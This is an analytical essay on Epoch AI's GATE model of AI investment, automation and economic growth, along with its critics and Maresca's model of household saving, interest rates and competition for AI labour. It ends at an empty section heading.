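*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates both how much people invest in AI and what that investment buys. A forecast that starts from OpenAI's spending plans can estimate what the money would buy, but it cannot explain why OpenAI would spend that much, or how the plans would change if AI became more profitable. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do more of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research. The date of full automation is a result of the model, not an input, so it moves whenever something changes how much people invest.

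### From a dollar to an automated task

AI investment in GATE can go to three places: chips, research on better chips, and research on better algorithms. A better chip design helps only with chips bought from then on, whereas a better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful. If $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms and $R$ is spending on software research, then

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = k\,S^{-\beta}R^{\theta}$$

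where $k$ is a constant. As before, $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find and $\theta$ how much extra research helps. (The paper uses other letters.) The equation for hardware has the same form. The default $\theta$ is only 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by about 10%. Progress also slows as algorithms approach a ceiling, which is 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency by default.

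Buying chips quickly is expensive, because factories and suppliers can't expand overnight. If $x$ is the amount of new hardware added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, then with the default settings

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{replacement value of existing stock}} = \frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8}$$

Adding 10% to the stock of chips costs about a third more than the ordinary price, adding 100% costs ten times that price, and adding 200% costs 39 times. When spending is very high, doubling it buys only about 19% more chips. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

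Some of the compute goes into training AI systems. A system's capabilities depend on the effective compute used to train it, multiplied by a bonus for letting it think for longer. About 10% of tasks are automated at the start. That share begins to rise when effective training compute, including the bonus, reaches roughly $10^{30.5}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs). Each further tenfold increase automates another 15 percentage points of tasks, until all tasks are automated at $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The bonus multiplies that by about 300, but the result must still grow about 200-fold before automation begins to spread.

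The upper figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's work on how much compute is needed to train transformative AI, which she based partly on estimates for the human brain. Epoch AI considers anything from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ plausible, so one of the most important inputs to the arrival date is uncertain by a factor of a hundred million.

The remaining compute runs "digital workers". The number of them on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one human. That requirement ranges from $10^{15}$ effective FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to $10^{24}$ for the hardest. World output is then

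$$Y = A\,W^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

where $A$ is a constant, $K$ is ordinary capital and $W$ is effective labour, which combines the work that people and AI systems do on every task. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of labour on one holds back the value of the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it is a common reason for doubting that AI could produce explosive growth.

GATE's parameter for this effect, $\rho$, is −0.65 by default. If AI could do a share $f$ of tasks in unlimited quantities and all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, effective labour would be $(1-f)^{1/\rho-1}$ times its level without AI. If displaced workers could not move, the multiple would be $(1-f)^{1/\rho}$.

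| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour if displaced workers move | If they cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |

These are upper limits, since digital workers need compute. But they help explain why growth in GATE takes off long before full automation, despite the bottlenecks.

### One planner, 160 years

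In each year someone has to divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divide the chips between training and running AI. GATE gives all these decisions to a social planner, who chooses them to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(d-n)t}\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt$$

Here $c$ is consumption per person, $d$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year) and $n$ is population growth (0.25%). The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption rises. At the default of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by almost two thirds. This limits how much the planner will take from people today to benefit their much richer successors.

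No formula gives the answer, so a computer searches for it. It starts with a guess for every year's decisions, calculates the resulting consumption, and adjusts each decision in the direction that improves the total, repeating this until it finds no worthwhile improvement. The search normally covers 160 years, but the results include only the first 80, because a planner with no future years to consider would stop investing near the end and distort the final years.

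By default, GATE's planner knows from the start how much compute full automation requires, so its beliefs are always correct, as in the toy model with rational expectations. But the planner also controls everyone's investment, which is a much stronger assumption. In the earlier example, investors could settle on an arrival probability of either 4% or 12%, and each belief was self-fulfilling. A planner would compare the two outcomes and build the data centres if they were worth the cost. Real investors might stay at 4%, but GATE cannot represent that outcome.

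### The default run

When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, the planner in the default run immediately invested 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), by two of the model's builders, gives a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or about 24% of output. They explain that the world pays workers around $50 trillion a year, so if AI will eventually do all that work, it can be worth spending a large part of a year's income to make that happen sooner. Most of this investment comes before AI has produced much of value.

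GATE's best-known result is that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do 30% of tasks, and exceeding 30% takes 50–70% of tasks. These shares count the tasks AI could do, whether or not it is actually doing them. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They pointed out that output would have to rise by an average of around a quarter across industries, including mining and cleaning, even though clinical trials and housing shortages would still exist. Potlogea and Ho also consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

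Benzell mentions in passing a default date of "2040 or 2035" for full automation, so the date is best treated as approximate. He and Fradkin also changed some settings in the online version while they talked.

| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Default | 23% growth in 2027, full automation around 2035–2040 |
| Automation starts later, at about $10^{32}$ FLOP | Very fast growth begins in 2028, full automation is slightly later |
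| Full automation needs $10^{41}$ FLOP | Full automation comes after 2050, but growth still reaches 10% in 2030 |

In the last row, full automation moves by decades but the growth surge moves by only a few years, because GATE sets the start of automation as a fraction of the distance from today's compute to full automation. Raising the compute needed for full automation from $10^{36.5}$ to $10^{41}$ moves the starting point only from about $10^{30.5}$ to $10^{32.6}$. The same change in assumptions can therefore delay TAI by decades or by only a few years, depending on whether TAI means AI that can do every job or AI that makes the economy grow at 10% a year.

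Benzell and Fradkin objected that no permitted setting seemed to prevent a takeoff. A model that always predicts a takeoff is not very useful for judging how likely one is. But users can specify that some tasks will never be automated, and Epoch AI finds that growth up to that limit on automation looks much the same as long as the limit is high enough.

### The first two years

The planner's investment figures are already too high. Epoch AI put actual spending on AI compute at about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth of the planner's $25 trillion for 2025. Spending has grown fast since then, but OpenAI, one of the largest buyers, expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is one five-hundredth of the planner's 2025 figure. The world economy is still growing at roughly its usual 3% a year, and reaching 23% in 2027 would require an extraordinary acceleration.

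Epoch AI replies that GATE calculates what would be best, which may differ a lot from what people do. This is true, but it makes the model less useful for predicting when TAI will arrive, because that depends on what people do. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. They list reasons why real investors might hold back, including future regulation, taxes, doubts about robots, and flaws in GATE that investors can see, but they don't know which matters most.

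The last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates, so early investment is one of the few results that anyone can compare with reality. That result differs from actual investment by a factor of a hundred, and a new model is more likely to be wrong than the world's investors are.

GATE's dates may be less wrong than its investment figures, though. If the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since the start of 2025 and algorithms have improved by 70% a year (GATE's starting rate), then by GATE's formula the share of automatable tasks would begin to rise in mid-2027 and reach 30% in late 2028. GATE's default simulation reaches about 30% in 2027, so its planner spends a hundred times as much as anyone really did but gets there only a year or two earlier.

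This is mostly because buying chips quickly is expensive. In GATE, once spending is high, a hundredfold increase buys only about three times as many new chips. GATE's formula may well overstate these costs for the industry at its present size. If the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, the formula implies that buyers were paying about 39 times the ordinary price, which they were not. AI companies could take factory capacity from other uses, which gets harder as AI becomes a larger share of the chip market. If the true costs are lower, investment moves the date by more than GATE implies.

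### Investors who are unsure

GATE has an optional add-on in which the planner doesn't know how much of the economy AI can ever automate. The planner might think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will reach 100%. The planner can't tell which is true until automation passes 30%, and then learns that full automation is possible.

With more possibilities, the planner eliminates them one by one. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at four fifths, and 20% that it reaches every task. Once AI has automated more than half, the remaining chances should become 60% and 40%, because 30 and 20 are in that ratio. The formula in the *GATE* paper gives this result. The example in Epoch AI's documentation gives 55% and 45%, because it mistakenly splits the eliminated 50% equally.

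The planner learns only by training larger AI systems, so ten years without a larger training run would not change its beliefs. Real investors might start to lose faith in that time. This would create a small feedback loop in which doubt reduces investment, which delays the training run that would settle the question and so prolongs the doubt.

In GATE's uncertainty add-on, the true limit to automation is always the highest one the planner considers possible, so the planner can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. Uncertainty can therefore delay automation, but it can't lead investors to overvalue AI, for example by building for full automation when AI will stop at 30%.

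In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model, the source of GATE's method for setting when automation starts, investors wait for proof of AI's value, and investment jumps once people recognise it. This rule is crude because the modeller sets the timing and size of the jump, so a new tax or a change in investor mood has no effect unless the modeller adds it. Still, investors who respond to AI's achievements seem more realistic than a planner who spends a quarter of world output in advance.

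### Companies that cannot keep the benefits

The second add-on deals with research spillovers. If one company invents a better algorithm, its rivals will probably copy it, so the company earns only part of what the invention is worth to the world and has less reason to fund the research. GATE represents this by dividing the planner's research spending by an "R&D wedge". With a wedge of 10, the planner expects each research dollar to achieve only what ten cents would. The planner makes a complete plan on that basis and sticks to it, even as research goes better than expected.

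The paper and the documentation describe this add-on differently. In the paper's account of the solution method, research keeps its full productivity and only the planner's expectations are too low. According to the documentation, the wedge also reduces the real benefits of research, which would make the delay longer.

Potlogea and Ho tried a wedge of 10 and found that AI investment in 2025 barely changed. When they added uncertainty, with even odds that automation stops at 30% or reaches 100%, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

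The wedge has a small effect because, with $\theta$ at 0.14, cutting research spending to a tenth slows progress by only 28%, and because the wedge doesn't apply to chips. Uncertainty has a larger effect on spending, but it may not move the date much at first. If all the money went on chips, a cut from 24% of output to 15% would reduce the number of new chips by only about 11%, since the planner was paying so much to get them quickly. The loss would build up over the years until AI passed the 30% mark.

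Potlogea and Ho also ran both add-ons together with a third, which prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, the world economy grows at 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth still arrives near full automation. In the table of effective labour above, preventing those moves halves the effect of 50% automation, so that restriction alone could account for much of the slowdown in growth.

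### What a single planner leaves out

A model with a single planner leaves out competition between AI companies. Benzell argues that this competition wastes compute, because each company trains its own version of much the same system. He suggests dividing the training compute by five to account for five leading companies, though he suspects that this would delay automation by only about a year. GATE's formula supports his estimate of a short delay. A fivefold cut in the largest training run lowers the share of automatable tasks by about 10 percentage points, and at recent rates of progress, effective compute grows fivefold in around nine months.

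A race could also increase total spending if companies invest more for fear of losing. Fradkin guesses that spillovers matter more than racing and that companies therefore invest too little overall. Neither add-on can show which effect is larger, because each can only reduce investment.

The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, is more sympathetic to the planner. He notes that a planner's choices match those of competitive markets if people can trade everything they care about and nobody's research spills over to others. He calls GATE "an impressive achievement" and recommends publication. He mainly asks for the model to include taxes and subsidies that would push investment away from the planner's choice. GATE already lets users cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but they have to set these policies in advance, so the government in the model doesn't tighten its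 rules in response to TAI getting close.

Golub also points out that AI research can do harm, for example if people lose control of weapons or biological hazards, or if politics becomes less stable. Companies ignore much of this harm, just as they ignore the benefits to their competitors. GATE includes only the benefits, so its planner has no reason to slow down for safety, and any rule that delays AI will look like a pure loss unless it corrects some other distortion.

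The planner also acts for an average household, so GATE leaves out rich families trying to secure a larger share of future AI labour and poor families with nothing to invest. The average household has a reason to save less when it expects to be rich, but Benzell thinks GATE may understate how much this would reduce the money available for investment. Older people might see little point in saving for a boom that will mostly benefit others.

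Some of *GATE*'s limitations are technical. It leaves out training data and the new jobs that might appear as AI takes over old ones, and it assumes that software can replace people in physical work without anyone building robots. It also leaves out the difficulty of moving data between chips, which some researchers expect to limit training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. Full automation in the default run takes about $10^{30}$ FLOP of actual training compute, which is within that range, even with algorithms at their ceiling and the full bonus for thinking time. If the limit is at the lower end, no amount of spending can achieve full automation without a new way of training.

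Golub's largest technical worry is that GATE keeps the relationship between human and AI labour fixed. AI that starts by handling routine work for an expert may later supervise or replace her, and he thinks modelling this relationship more realistically could change GATE's predictions.

Potlogea and Ho reply that some critics think GATE leaves out too many obstacles, while others object that it leaves out AI's broader effect on productivity and the possibility that AI rapidly improves itself. Having critics on both sides doesn't show that the errors cancel. Potlogea and Ho also worry, reasonably, that adding one obstacle after another would amount to forcing the model to give a sensible-looking answer. They conclude that people should take explosive growth seriously without being confident in it, and they ask readers to treat GATE's results as qualitative. Read that way, GATE is good evidence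 that investment and automation could strongly reinforce each other, but poor evidence about when this would happen.

### Whether AI research can feed itself

In GATE, AI speeds up AI research mainly by making the world richer, which leaves more money to spend on that research. A dollar spent on research buys the same progress whether people or AI systems do the work. The model can therefore produce runaway improvement in software only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate of over 1,000% a year.

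Cunningham and colleagues study the more direct route, in which better AI does more of the research that improves AI. They judge that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough to pass the threshold of one, above which progress keeps accelerating by itself.

A rough calculation with numbers from other sources shows how AI could do much of the research without making progress accelerate. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1.25% more efficient. If AI did all the research and needed nothing else, the feedback loop between better algorithms and more research would have a strength of 1.25, and progress would accelerate.

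But researchers also need compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's progress, 1% more labour raises research output by only 0.55%, which reduces the loop to about 0.69. If AI accounts for half of labour's contribution, the loop falls to about 0.34. AI would still speed up research in these cases, but the speed-up would fade as ideas got harder to find. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop well below one.

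Cunningham and colleagues also count the loop in which AI revenue pays for more compute. This loop could bring the total above one. In the example where AI does all the research, it would need a strength of just over 0.31 to do so.

The result depends heavily on the value of 1.25, and estimates for different kinds of software range from 0.5 to 3. At 3, fully automated research would accelerate by itself even if compute were a bottleneck. At 0.5, it could not accelerate by itself even without that bottleneck, and progress would keep accelerating only if someone kept buying more machines.

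## Household saving when wealth decides who owns AI labour

Household savings pay for part of the investment in data centres. GATE models a single planner, but households may compete with each other. Expecting TAI might make them save less or much more, depending on who they think will own the AI.

### Why expecting TAI might discourage saving

Chow and colleagues start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

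$$r = d + m + \eta g$$

Here $d$ is the rate at which people discount the future, $m$ is the annual chance of human extinction and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. As in GATE, $\eta$ sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. (Chow and colleagues use other letters and fold extinction into the discount rate.)

The last two terms represent possible extinction and future riches, which are both reasons to save less when TAI seems close. People would rather spend now, or even borrow, but not everyone can borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

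With $d$ at 1% and $\eta$ at 1, consumption growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% annual chance of extinction adds only one percentage point to the rate.

Sensible people plan for the futures in which they survive, since their savings matter only in those. This doesn't undermine the extinction half of the argument, because the formula already includes it. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction each year still saves for the 98% chance that she survives, but slightly less than if she were sure of surviving.

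The growth half has more serious exceptions. If people are unsure how fast the economy will grow, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate by half of $\eta^2$ times the variance of growth. This reduction is usually small. At $\eta = 1$, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by half a percentage point. Two other exceptions could remove the effect of growth altogether. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. The same is true if AI keeps inventing things worth buying, because a rich person would still have good uses for more money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

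### The evidence on growth and death

To test the effect of growth, Chow and colleagues compare professional forecasts for 89 countries with real interest rates, which they measure from inflation-linked bonds where they can. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average. At that slope, 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, but a line fitted to ordinary growth rates is not reliable that far out.

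Changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates in these regressions. The results are also correlations, and a causal test based on new patents was still in progress in the November 2023 draft.

The evidence on death comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and when researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction might reduce saving by more than these studies suggest, because someone who expects to die young may still want to leave money to her children, while extinction would leave no heirs.

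Evidence from the Cold War is less consistent. As Chow and colleagues summarise it, Americans tended to save more when polls showed more fear of nuclear war, contrary to the theory. But in a comparison of 19 rich countries, those with more fear tended to save less, as the theory predicts.

All this gives reasonable support for the direction of the effect but little for its size. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and argued that either TAI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The formula may also leave out a reason to save.

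### Getting a share of the AI workforce

Maresca supplies one such reason, the competition for AI labour. The total amount of labour in his model doesn't change when TAI arrives, so one household can get a larger share, and the wages that come with it, only if others get less. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\text{average of }(k_j/K)^{\lambda}\text{ over all households}}$$

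Here $k_i$ is the household's capital, $K$ is average capital, and $l_i$ is the household's AI labour relative to the average. At $\lambda = 0$, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, as if the government gave each one an AI worker that exactly replaced its lost wages. At $\lambda = 1$, AI labour is proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more.

Suppose half of all households have 1.5 times the average wealth and the other half have 0.5 times. With $\lambda = 2$, squaring these numbers gives 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Dividing each square by 1.25 gives shares of 1.8 and 0.2 times the average share.

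| λ | Share of richer household | Share of poorer household | Richer compared with poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 times |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 times |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 81 times |

When $\lambda$ is above one, an extra dollar of capital also brings the richer household more AI labour than it would bring the poorer one, three times as much at $\lambda = 2$ and 27 times as much at $\lambda = 4$. The richer household needs the extra income less, so it wouldn't necessarily save 27 times as much. But wealthy households would still have a strong incentive to compete for AI labour, while poor ones might reasonably stop trying.

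This example uses only the allocation formula. In the model that Maresca actually solves, every household starts with the same wealth.

### What an extra dollar of capital is worth

A household that saves a dollar gives up the pleasure of spending it. It keeps saving until that loss equals what it expects to gain. Let $u'(c)$ be the value of an extra dollar to a household that consumes $c$, and let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on next year compared with this one. (Maresca writes β, which already stands for how quickly ideas get harder to find.) For capital, the condition is

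$$u'(c_t) = \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1+r_k)\,u'(c_{t+1})\right] + S$$

where $r_k$ is the capital rental rate and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over whether or not TAI arrives next year. Without $S$, this is the usual condition for saving. $S$ is the strategic premium:

$$S = p\,\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\delta^{i}\,w_{t+i}\,u'(c^{TAI}_{t+i})$$

If a household owns as much as everyone else, a 1% increase in its capital raises its share of AI labour by $\lambda$ per cent, so one more dollar adds $\lambda/k$ units of AI labour. Each unit earns the wage $w$ every year after TAI arrives. The household weights those wages by what an extra dollar will be worth to it in that richer future, discounts them, and multiplies by $p$, the chance that TAI arrives next year. Only next year's chance appears because keeping the capital for another year gives the household another chance then.

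Bonds earn an interest rate $r_b$ but don't affect the household's share of AI labour, so their condition has no $S$. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$\delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r_b-r_k)\,u'(c_{t+1})\right] = S$$

If there is any chance of TAI next year and $\lambda$ is above zero, bonds have to pay a higher return than capital. Otherwise everyone would want to borrow to buy capital.

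The premium is surprisingly large. Maresca sets $\delta$ to 0.99, $\eta$ to 1 and capital's share of income to 36%. With those values, and before households change their behaviour, a 1% chance of TAI next year at $\lambda = 1$ is worth about as much as ten extra percentage points of return on capital, because a larger share of AI labour pays out for ever and the household barely discounts the future. With $\eta = 1$, a 1% rise in income also adds as much to a rich household's well-being as to a poor one's, so getting richer doesn't make people care less about their share.

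The premium depends heavily on this last assumption. With GATE's value of 1.45 for $\eta$, the same rough calculation makes the premium more than 90% smaller, because households that expect to be very rich have less use for extra wages. A model with that value could still predict more saving, but probably much less than Maresca finds.

### Maresca's results

Maresca's model gives these interest rates in the first year after households start to expect TAI, under the Cotra and Metaculus timelines:

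| λ | Cotra, 1-year rate | Cotra, 30-year rate | Metaculus, 1-year rate | Metaculus, 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

If nobody expected TAI, the rate in the model would be about 2.8%. At $\lambda = 0$, expecting TAI therefore hardly changes the one-year rate, but it raises the 30-year rate a lot. The payout from a 30-year bond is worth very little to someone who has become immensely rich by the time it matures, so the bond's price depends mainly on the chance that TAI hasn't arrived by then. If that chance is 30%, the 30-year rate rises by about four percentage points.

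The one-year rate is higher under the Metaculus timeline because transformative AI is more likely to arrive in the next few years under that timeline. Most of the increase from raising $\lambda$ comes between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Raising it above 1 has little effect, probably because households are already saving so much that any further cut in spending would be painful.

At $\lambda = 1$, households begin by saving about 80% of output, compared with about 29% in an economy without TAI under Maresca's settings. At $\lambda = 0$, saving falls instead, and is negative for the first 5 to 12 years as households run down their capital to spend more now. Maresca accepts that these saving rates are extreme and expects real households to respond less. He relies on the more general result that competition for AI labour can raise saving and interest rates together.

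After TAI arrives, interest rates rise towards a much higher level. Maresca gives this level as about 35% in his text, but his equation 2 gives 1.30/0.99 − 1, or about 31%. Chow and colleagues also give about 31% in their example of 30% growth.

### High interest rates with plenty of money

In this model, interest rates rise only on bonds, even though more saving normally makes borrowing cheaper. Every household would like to borrow to buy capital and none wants to lend, so the bond rate rises until households stop trying to borrow. Meanwhile, the rental rate on capital falls as households accumulate more of it. A company could raise money cheaply by selling shares to these households, even if one-year bonds paid 16%.

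This result depends on the debatable assumption that only a household's capital counts in the formula for control of AI labour. Maresca says richer households might win that control through markets or politics, but someone with ten million dollars in bonds could presumably hire lobbyists or buy AI companies about as easily as someone with the same amount in factories. If bonds counted too, the strategic premium would appear in both conditions and cancel out. Bonds and capital would then pay about the same return, which would fall as capital accumulated. Households would still save a great deal, but the interest rates of 10% to 16% would disappear.

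Maresca has since found a different reason why interest rates might not rise. His newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models households that differ from one another. In the model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

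*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's work on bond yields, describes two ways AI could lower the return on safe bonds. In the first, good news about AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The households whose choices set the price of safe bonds may then expect to consume less in future, even as the economy gets richer, and so accept a lower return on those bonds. In the second, an argument by the economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save much of their income and push up demand for safe assets.

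High interest rates are therefore a poor guide to whether households are helping to fund AI. In Maresca's first model, the one-year bond rate is above its usual level at both $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, but saving falls sharply at $\lambda = 0$ and rises sharply at $\lambda = 1$.

### If saving could bring the date closer

Suppose the arrival probability in Maresca's model rose with the amount of capital. The following thought experiment is based on his equations, but he did not simulate it.

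At $\lambda = 0$, people who expect TAI sooner save less. The economy then has less capital, which makes TAI less likely to arrive soon and partly cancels the original change in expectations. At $\lambda = 1$, people who expect TAI sooner save more, so their expectations help make TAI arrive sooner. In the toy loop, the household channel would subtract from the feedback strength at $\lambda = 0$ and add to it at $\lambda = 1$.

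The switch happens at some value of $\lambda$ between zero and one that would also depend on $\eta$. When $\eta$ is high, people care less about extra income once they are rich, so it would take a higher $\lambda$ to make them save more. Maresca notes that saving might rise even at $\lambda = 0$ if $\eta$ is low enough.

If this is right, a believable promise to share AI income equally could delay TAI even if it placed no restrictions on AI companies. It would remove households' reason to compete for a larger share and leave only their reasons to spend. But if households expected the government to break the promise later, they would keep saving.

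The effect would take time to build up. If households saved 80% of output, the capital stock would grow by about 9% in the first year instead of its usual 1.8%. With the toy model's elasticity of 0.4, a 5% arrival probability would rise only to about 5.15%. The probability could rise much more if most of the extra saving went into AI rather than into capital of every kind. The extra saving would be around half of output, about twice what GATE's planner spends on AI.

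### Who counts the effect on the date

If the arrival date of transformative AI depended on capital, an ordinary household's saving condition would stay the same, because no such household can noticeably change the date. Suppose the world invests $1 trillion a year in AI, and the annual probability of arrival is 5%, with an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to investment. A household that adds $10,000 raises that probability by about one in five billion. An investor who adds $100 billion raises it from 5% to 5.2%, which shortens the average wait by about nine months.

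The large investor would have a reason to care about that. Its saving condition would have an extra term:

$$\delta\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial k}\left(V_{TAI}-V_{\text{no TAI}}\right)$$

This term is how much one more dollar of investment raises the probability that TAI arrives, multiplied by how much better off the investor would be if it did. If TAI would make the investor worse off, for example by replacing its main business, the term is negative and the investor has a reason to invest less.

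A social planner would consider how saving affects everyone by changing when transformative AI arrives. The planner would ignore the competition for shares of AI labour, because one household's gain is another's loss. Households instead consider what they would win from each other and ignore their effect on the arrival date. They could therefore save too much or too little, depending on which of these two effects is larger.

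Maresca describes the race to save as a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each household spends less today to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead because they all do the same. They would all be better off if they agreed to save less. One critic objected that household saving will help to pay for data centres and other AI infrastructure, which will bring TAI and its benefits sooner. If so, high saving would not be self-defeating.

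Maresca agreed that the criticism was reasonable and that his model misses the link between investment and timelines, though he thought that link might be hard to model realistically. He still thought the race was important, and suspected that both mechanisms are at work. As an example of the race, he cited Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's prediction that everyone would rush to build more computing capacity. He added that his paper was mainly about interest rates and wasn't meant to make strong claims about what is good for society.

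The critic is right that the prisoner's dilemma follows from fixing the date when TAI arrives. But that doesn't mean the race produces the right amount of saving, because households in the model aren't saving to make TAI arrive sooner. They might do a lot of good by accident if TAI arrived sooner and went well, but the race would be worse than Maresca's model suggests if an earlier arrival left less time to make TAI safe.

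### Who would want TAI sooner

Richer and poorer households may also disagree about whether it is good for TAI to arrive earlier. In the example above, the poorer household loses much of its labour income when TAI arrives, but what remains then grows much faster. The table shows how long that income takes to catch up with what the household would have earned without TAI. It assumes that wages would have grown by 1.8% a year, and that income from AI labour grows by either 30% a year, as in Maresca's first model, or 11%, as in his later one.

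| λ | Labour income just after TAI | Years to catch up at 30% growth | Years to catch up at 11% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | One fifth | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | One forty-first | 15 | 43 |

These numbers also show roughly who would prefer TAI to arrive later. A one-year delay would give a poorer household another year of full wages but leave it a year behind on growth from then on. Someone who lives on labour income, has an $\eta$ of 1 and doesn't discount the future would benefit from a delay if she expects to live for fewer years than roughly the number in the table. At $\lambda = 2$ and 11% growth, for example, a 75-year-old would probably prefer a delay and a 25-year-old would not. The richer household's labour income rises as soon as TAI arrives, so it would prefer TAI sooner at any age.

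At 30% growth, even most poor people would gain from TAI arriving early if they could get through the first few years. But they may not be able to, because at $\lambda = 4$ someone who earned $60,000 before TAI would have less than $1,500 in the first year after it. People facing that would have good reason to demand redistribution or delay, and the date could become a political conflict.

### Would wealth really buy AI labour?

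Nobody has measured $\lambda$. Maresca thinks it is plausibly at least one, because the wealthiest people have more market power and are better placed to put AI to use. This is a reasonable guess, but the model doesn't include a mechanism for turning wealth into control of AI labour.

The assumption that the supply of AI labour is fixed is more questionable. Once AI can do a job, someone can usually build more chips and run more copies of it. A *Discussion* on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco describes a model by Yale economist Pascual Restrepo in which growth after AGI comes from computing resources that keep accumulating. If households could buy more AI workers later by buying more compute, having less wealth when TAI arrived would matter less. Maresca considers modelling AI labour as something people can accumulate, but leaves this for future research because it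 would make the model much more complicated.

There may still be a race if something else stays scarce, such as land, energy or political power. A company that got ahead early might also reinvest its profits fast enough to stay ahead. But these arguments apply to particular assets and companies, and owning more capital in general might not help much.

Maresca also assumes that AI replaces all human labour at once. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's argument that much of today's work may never be automated, because it isn't important enough to future growth to be worth the computing power. If so, workers keep some of their wages and households have less to compete for. How suddenly wages change would also matter. In Restrepo's model, they adjust smoothly if the use of AI is limited by a lack of computing power, and abruptly if it is limited by what AI can do. A smooth change would give households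 years to buy AI assets after automation began, so they would have less need to rush beforehand.

### Can household savings reach AI companies?

Maresca's model has only one kind of capital, so any household that saves owns a bit of everything. Real households might put their savings into a bank account, a pension or a bigger house. Some of that money reaches AI companies indirectly, for example when a pension fund buys a chip maker's shares or a bank lends to the builder of a data centre. But much of it pays for things unrelated to AI, such as a bigger house, which does nothing to bring TAI closer.

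A model in which every dollar saved adds to AI capital could greatly overstate the effect of household saving. World output is around $100 trillion a year, so if households saved one more percentage point of it, they would save another $1 trillion. If a fiftieth of that reached AI companies, they would have $20 billion more to spend, about a tenth of what the world spent on AI compute in 2024. The model would instead give them the full $1 trillion.

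Most people also can't buy shares in private AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this restriction. In the model, investors buy AI stocks as insurance against an AI singularity that would reduce their own consumption, and they push up the price of those stocks because they can't trade private AI capital. The restriction also distorts the development of AI, which gives the government a reason to transfer income. Chen, who is at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents generate the whole paper apart from the preface, so its results need more checking than usual. The restriction is realistic, though. If AI labour goes mainly to the owners of a few private companies, an ordinary family can't gain much of it by saving more, and $\lambda$ would describe competition among the very rich.

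### What households say they will do

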